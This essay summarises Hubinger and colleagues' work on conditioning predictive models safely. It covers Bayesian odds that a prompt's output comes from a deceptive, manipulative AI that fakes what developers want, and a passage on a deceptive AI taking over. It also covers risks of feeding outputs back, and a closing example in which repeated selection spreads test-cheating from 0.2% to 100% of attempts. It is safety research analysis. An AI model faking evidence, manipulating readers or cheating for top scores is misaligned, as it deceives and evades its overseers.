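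They worry far more about prompts that point to an AI author. An exceptionally strong game of chess almost certainly came from exceptional human players in 1990, but by 2022 a sufficiently strong game almost certainly came from a computer. Much the same inference now applies to code and mathematics, so asking for better work increasingly means asking for an AI's work. If the work is good enough, the AI that produced it may be one that would try to manipulate its readers.

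Bayes' rule gives this worry a definite form. Let m be the probability, according to the model, that a malign and very capable AI already exists, f the chance that such an AI would produce the document in the prompt, and g the probability that humans produce it honestly. The odds that the author is the AI are then

m f / g.

With m at one in 10,000, g at one in a million and f close to 1, the odds are 100 to 1. Hubinger and colleagues justify an f close to 1 with the strong assumption that the AI knows what developers will ask for and can fake it. With f at one in 1,000, the odds fall to 1 to 10, though few people would accept that risk either.

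A prompt can describe a world with less AI in it, such as one where a disaster has hit the chip factories or where some alignment researchers have survived a nuclear war. This makes future AI systems less likely, but it does nothing about a system that already exists and could fake the evidence, and each unlikely detail also lowers g. Hubinger and colleagues conclude that m limits how improbable a safe prompt can be. Training only on older text would lower m but make the model less capable. Without some measure like this, they note, the proposal works only in worlds that were going to be safe anyway.

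The argument had already come up in the comments on *Conditioning Generative Models*. One commenter feared that the most likely world without computer simulations is one that a deceptive AI has taken over. Someone replied by asking why that would be more likely than people simply behaving oddly, given that the model learned its probabilities from ordinary data. The answer depends on the values of m, f and g in the particular model, which neither of them had measured.

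Another commenter doubted that a model would simulate worlds at all, pointing out that AlphaFold predicts the structure of proteins without simulating how they fold. If language models mostly reproduce the features of expert writing without simulating the process that produced it, there is less danger from simulated superintelligences, but also less hope of getting a model to produce research from the year 4000.

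Hubinger and colleagues were able to test whether models accept a stated date. GPT-3.5 often judged newspaper articles inauthentic when they carried a date after 2022, although it accepted the same articles with earlier dates. Its judgments were erratic. It might reject an article dated 2050 but accept it when dated 2100, and it accepted a report of snow in New York in July. The researchers also dropped an example in which a future date had seemed to improve the output, after further tests left them unsure that the effect was real. These models are long obsolete, and their developer had already trained them to follow instructions, so the results are weak evidence about pure predictors or current systems.

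The most practical advice in *Conditioning Predictive Models* is to avoid prompts more improbable than the work requires. A developer can order prompts from the most ordinary to the most improbable, measure the quality of the work at each step, and stop when it no longer improves, because going further adds risk without adding capability. This keeps conditioning usable up to the level of the best conceivable group of humans. Beyond that level, Hubinger and colleagues accept that the model will almost certainly predict an AI author and that conditioning stops being safe.

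### Feeding the outputs back

If one prompt safely yields a year of research, a developer might put that research into the next prompt as though it existed today and ask for another year's worth. But a year of research is much less likely to appear overnight than over a year. If each round makes it 100 times less likely that humans honestly produced the research, three rounds make it a million times less likely, while the probability that an AI faked everything hardly changes.

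Hubinger and colleagues therefore prefer many short runs in parallel, each from its own plausible prompt. This suits problems that divide into independent parts. The number of safe runs is limited, though, because if each run has an independent chance p of producing a deceptive AI's work, we should expect such a result within about 1/p runs. If the model already puts all its probability on deceptive AIs being common, or on their being rare, the runs succeed or fail together, and extra runs add little risk.

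A prediction can also change what it predicts. If traders act on a model's forecast that a share price will fall, their selling may make the forecast correct, and a forecast of a rise might have come true as well. The exact target then depends on which forecast the model gives, so it is no longer a single distribution. Hubinger and colleagues suggest asking only about the past, or about worlds in which nobody uses such predictions, but the second premise is unlikely.

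Training a model on its selected outputs changes the base distribution. Six rounds of selecting the top tenth of answers and retraining the model to imitate them perfectly give the same distribution as one selection with q = 0.000001. The retrained model needs only one draw per answer instead of a million, but it can produce catastrophes just as often as that single selection would. Each round looks mild because its factor of 10 is relative to the previous model rather than the original.

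One reply to *Quantilizers and Generative Models* proposes a scheme of this kind, in which the model always produces merely "pretty good" biology while the standard for "pretty good" gradually rises. Jermyn's post had warned that directly requesting superhuman work might produce a deceptive AI, and a gradual path might avoid that sudden switch. Jermyn found this only slightly reassuring, since a continuous path can still end at a dangerous model.

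The drift can also speed up. Suppose one of 10,000 recorded attempts at a task gets a top score by cheating, and a model learns to imitate the best 5%. The model will cheat in 0.2% of its new attempts. If the developer replaces the old records with these attempts and again selects the best 5%, the share rises to 4%, and further rounds raise it to 80% and then 100%. Keeping the cut-off at the score that marked the original top 5% would hold cheating at 0.2%, because every later attempt would pass and further rounds would filter nothing out. It would also stop those rounds from improving the model.
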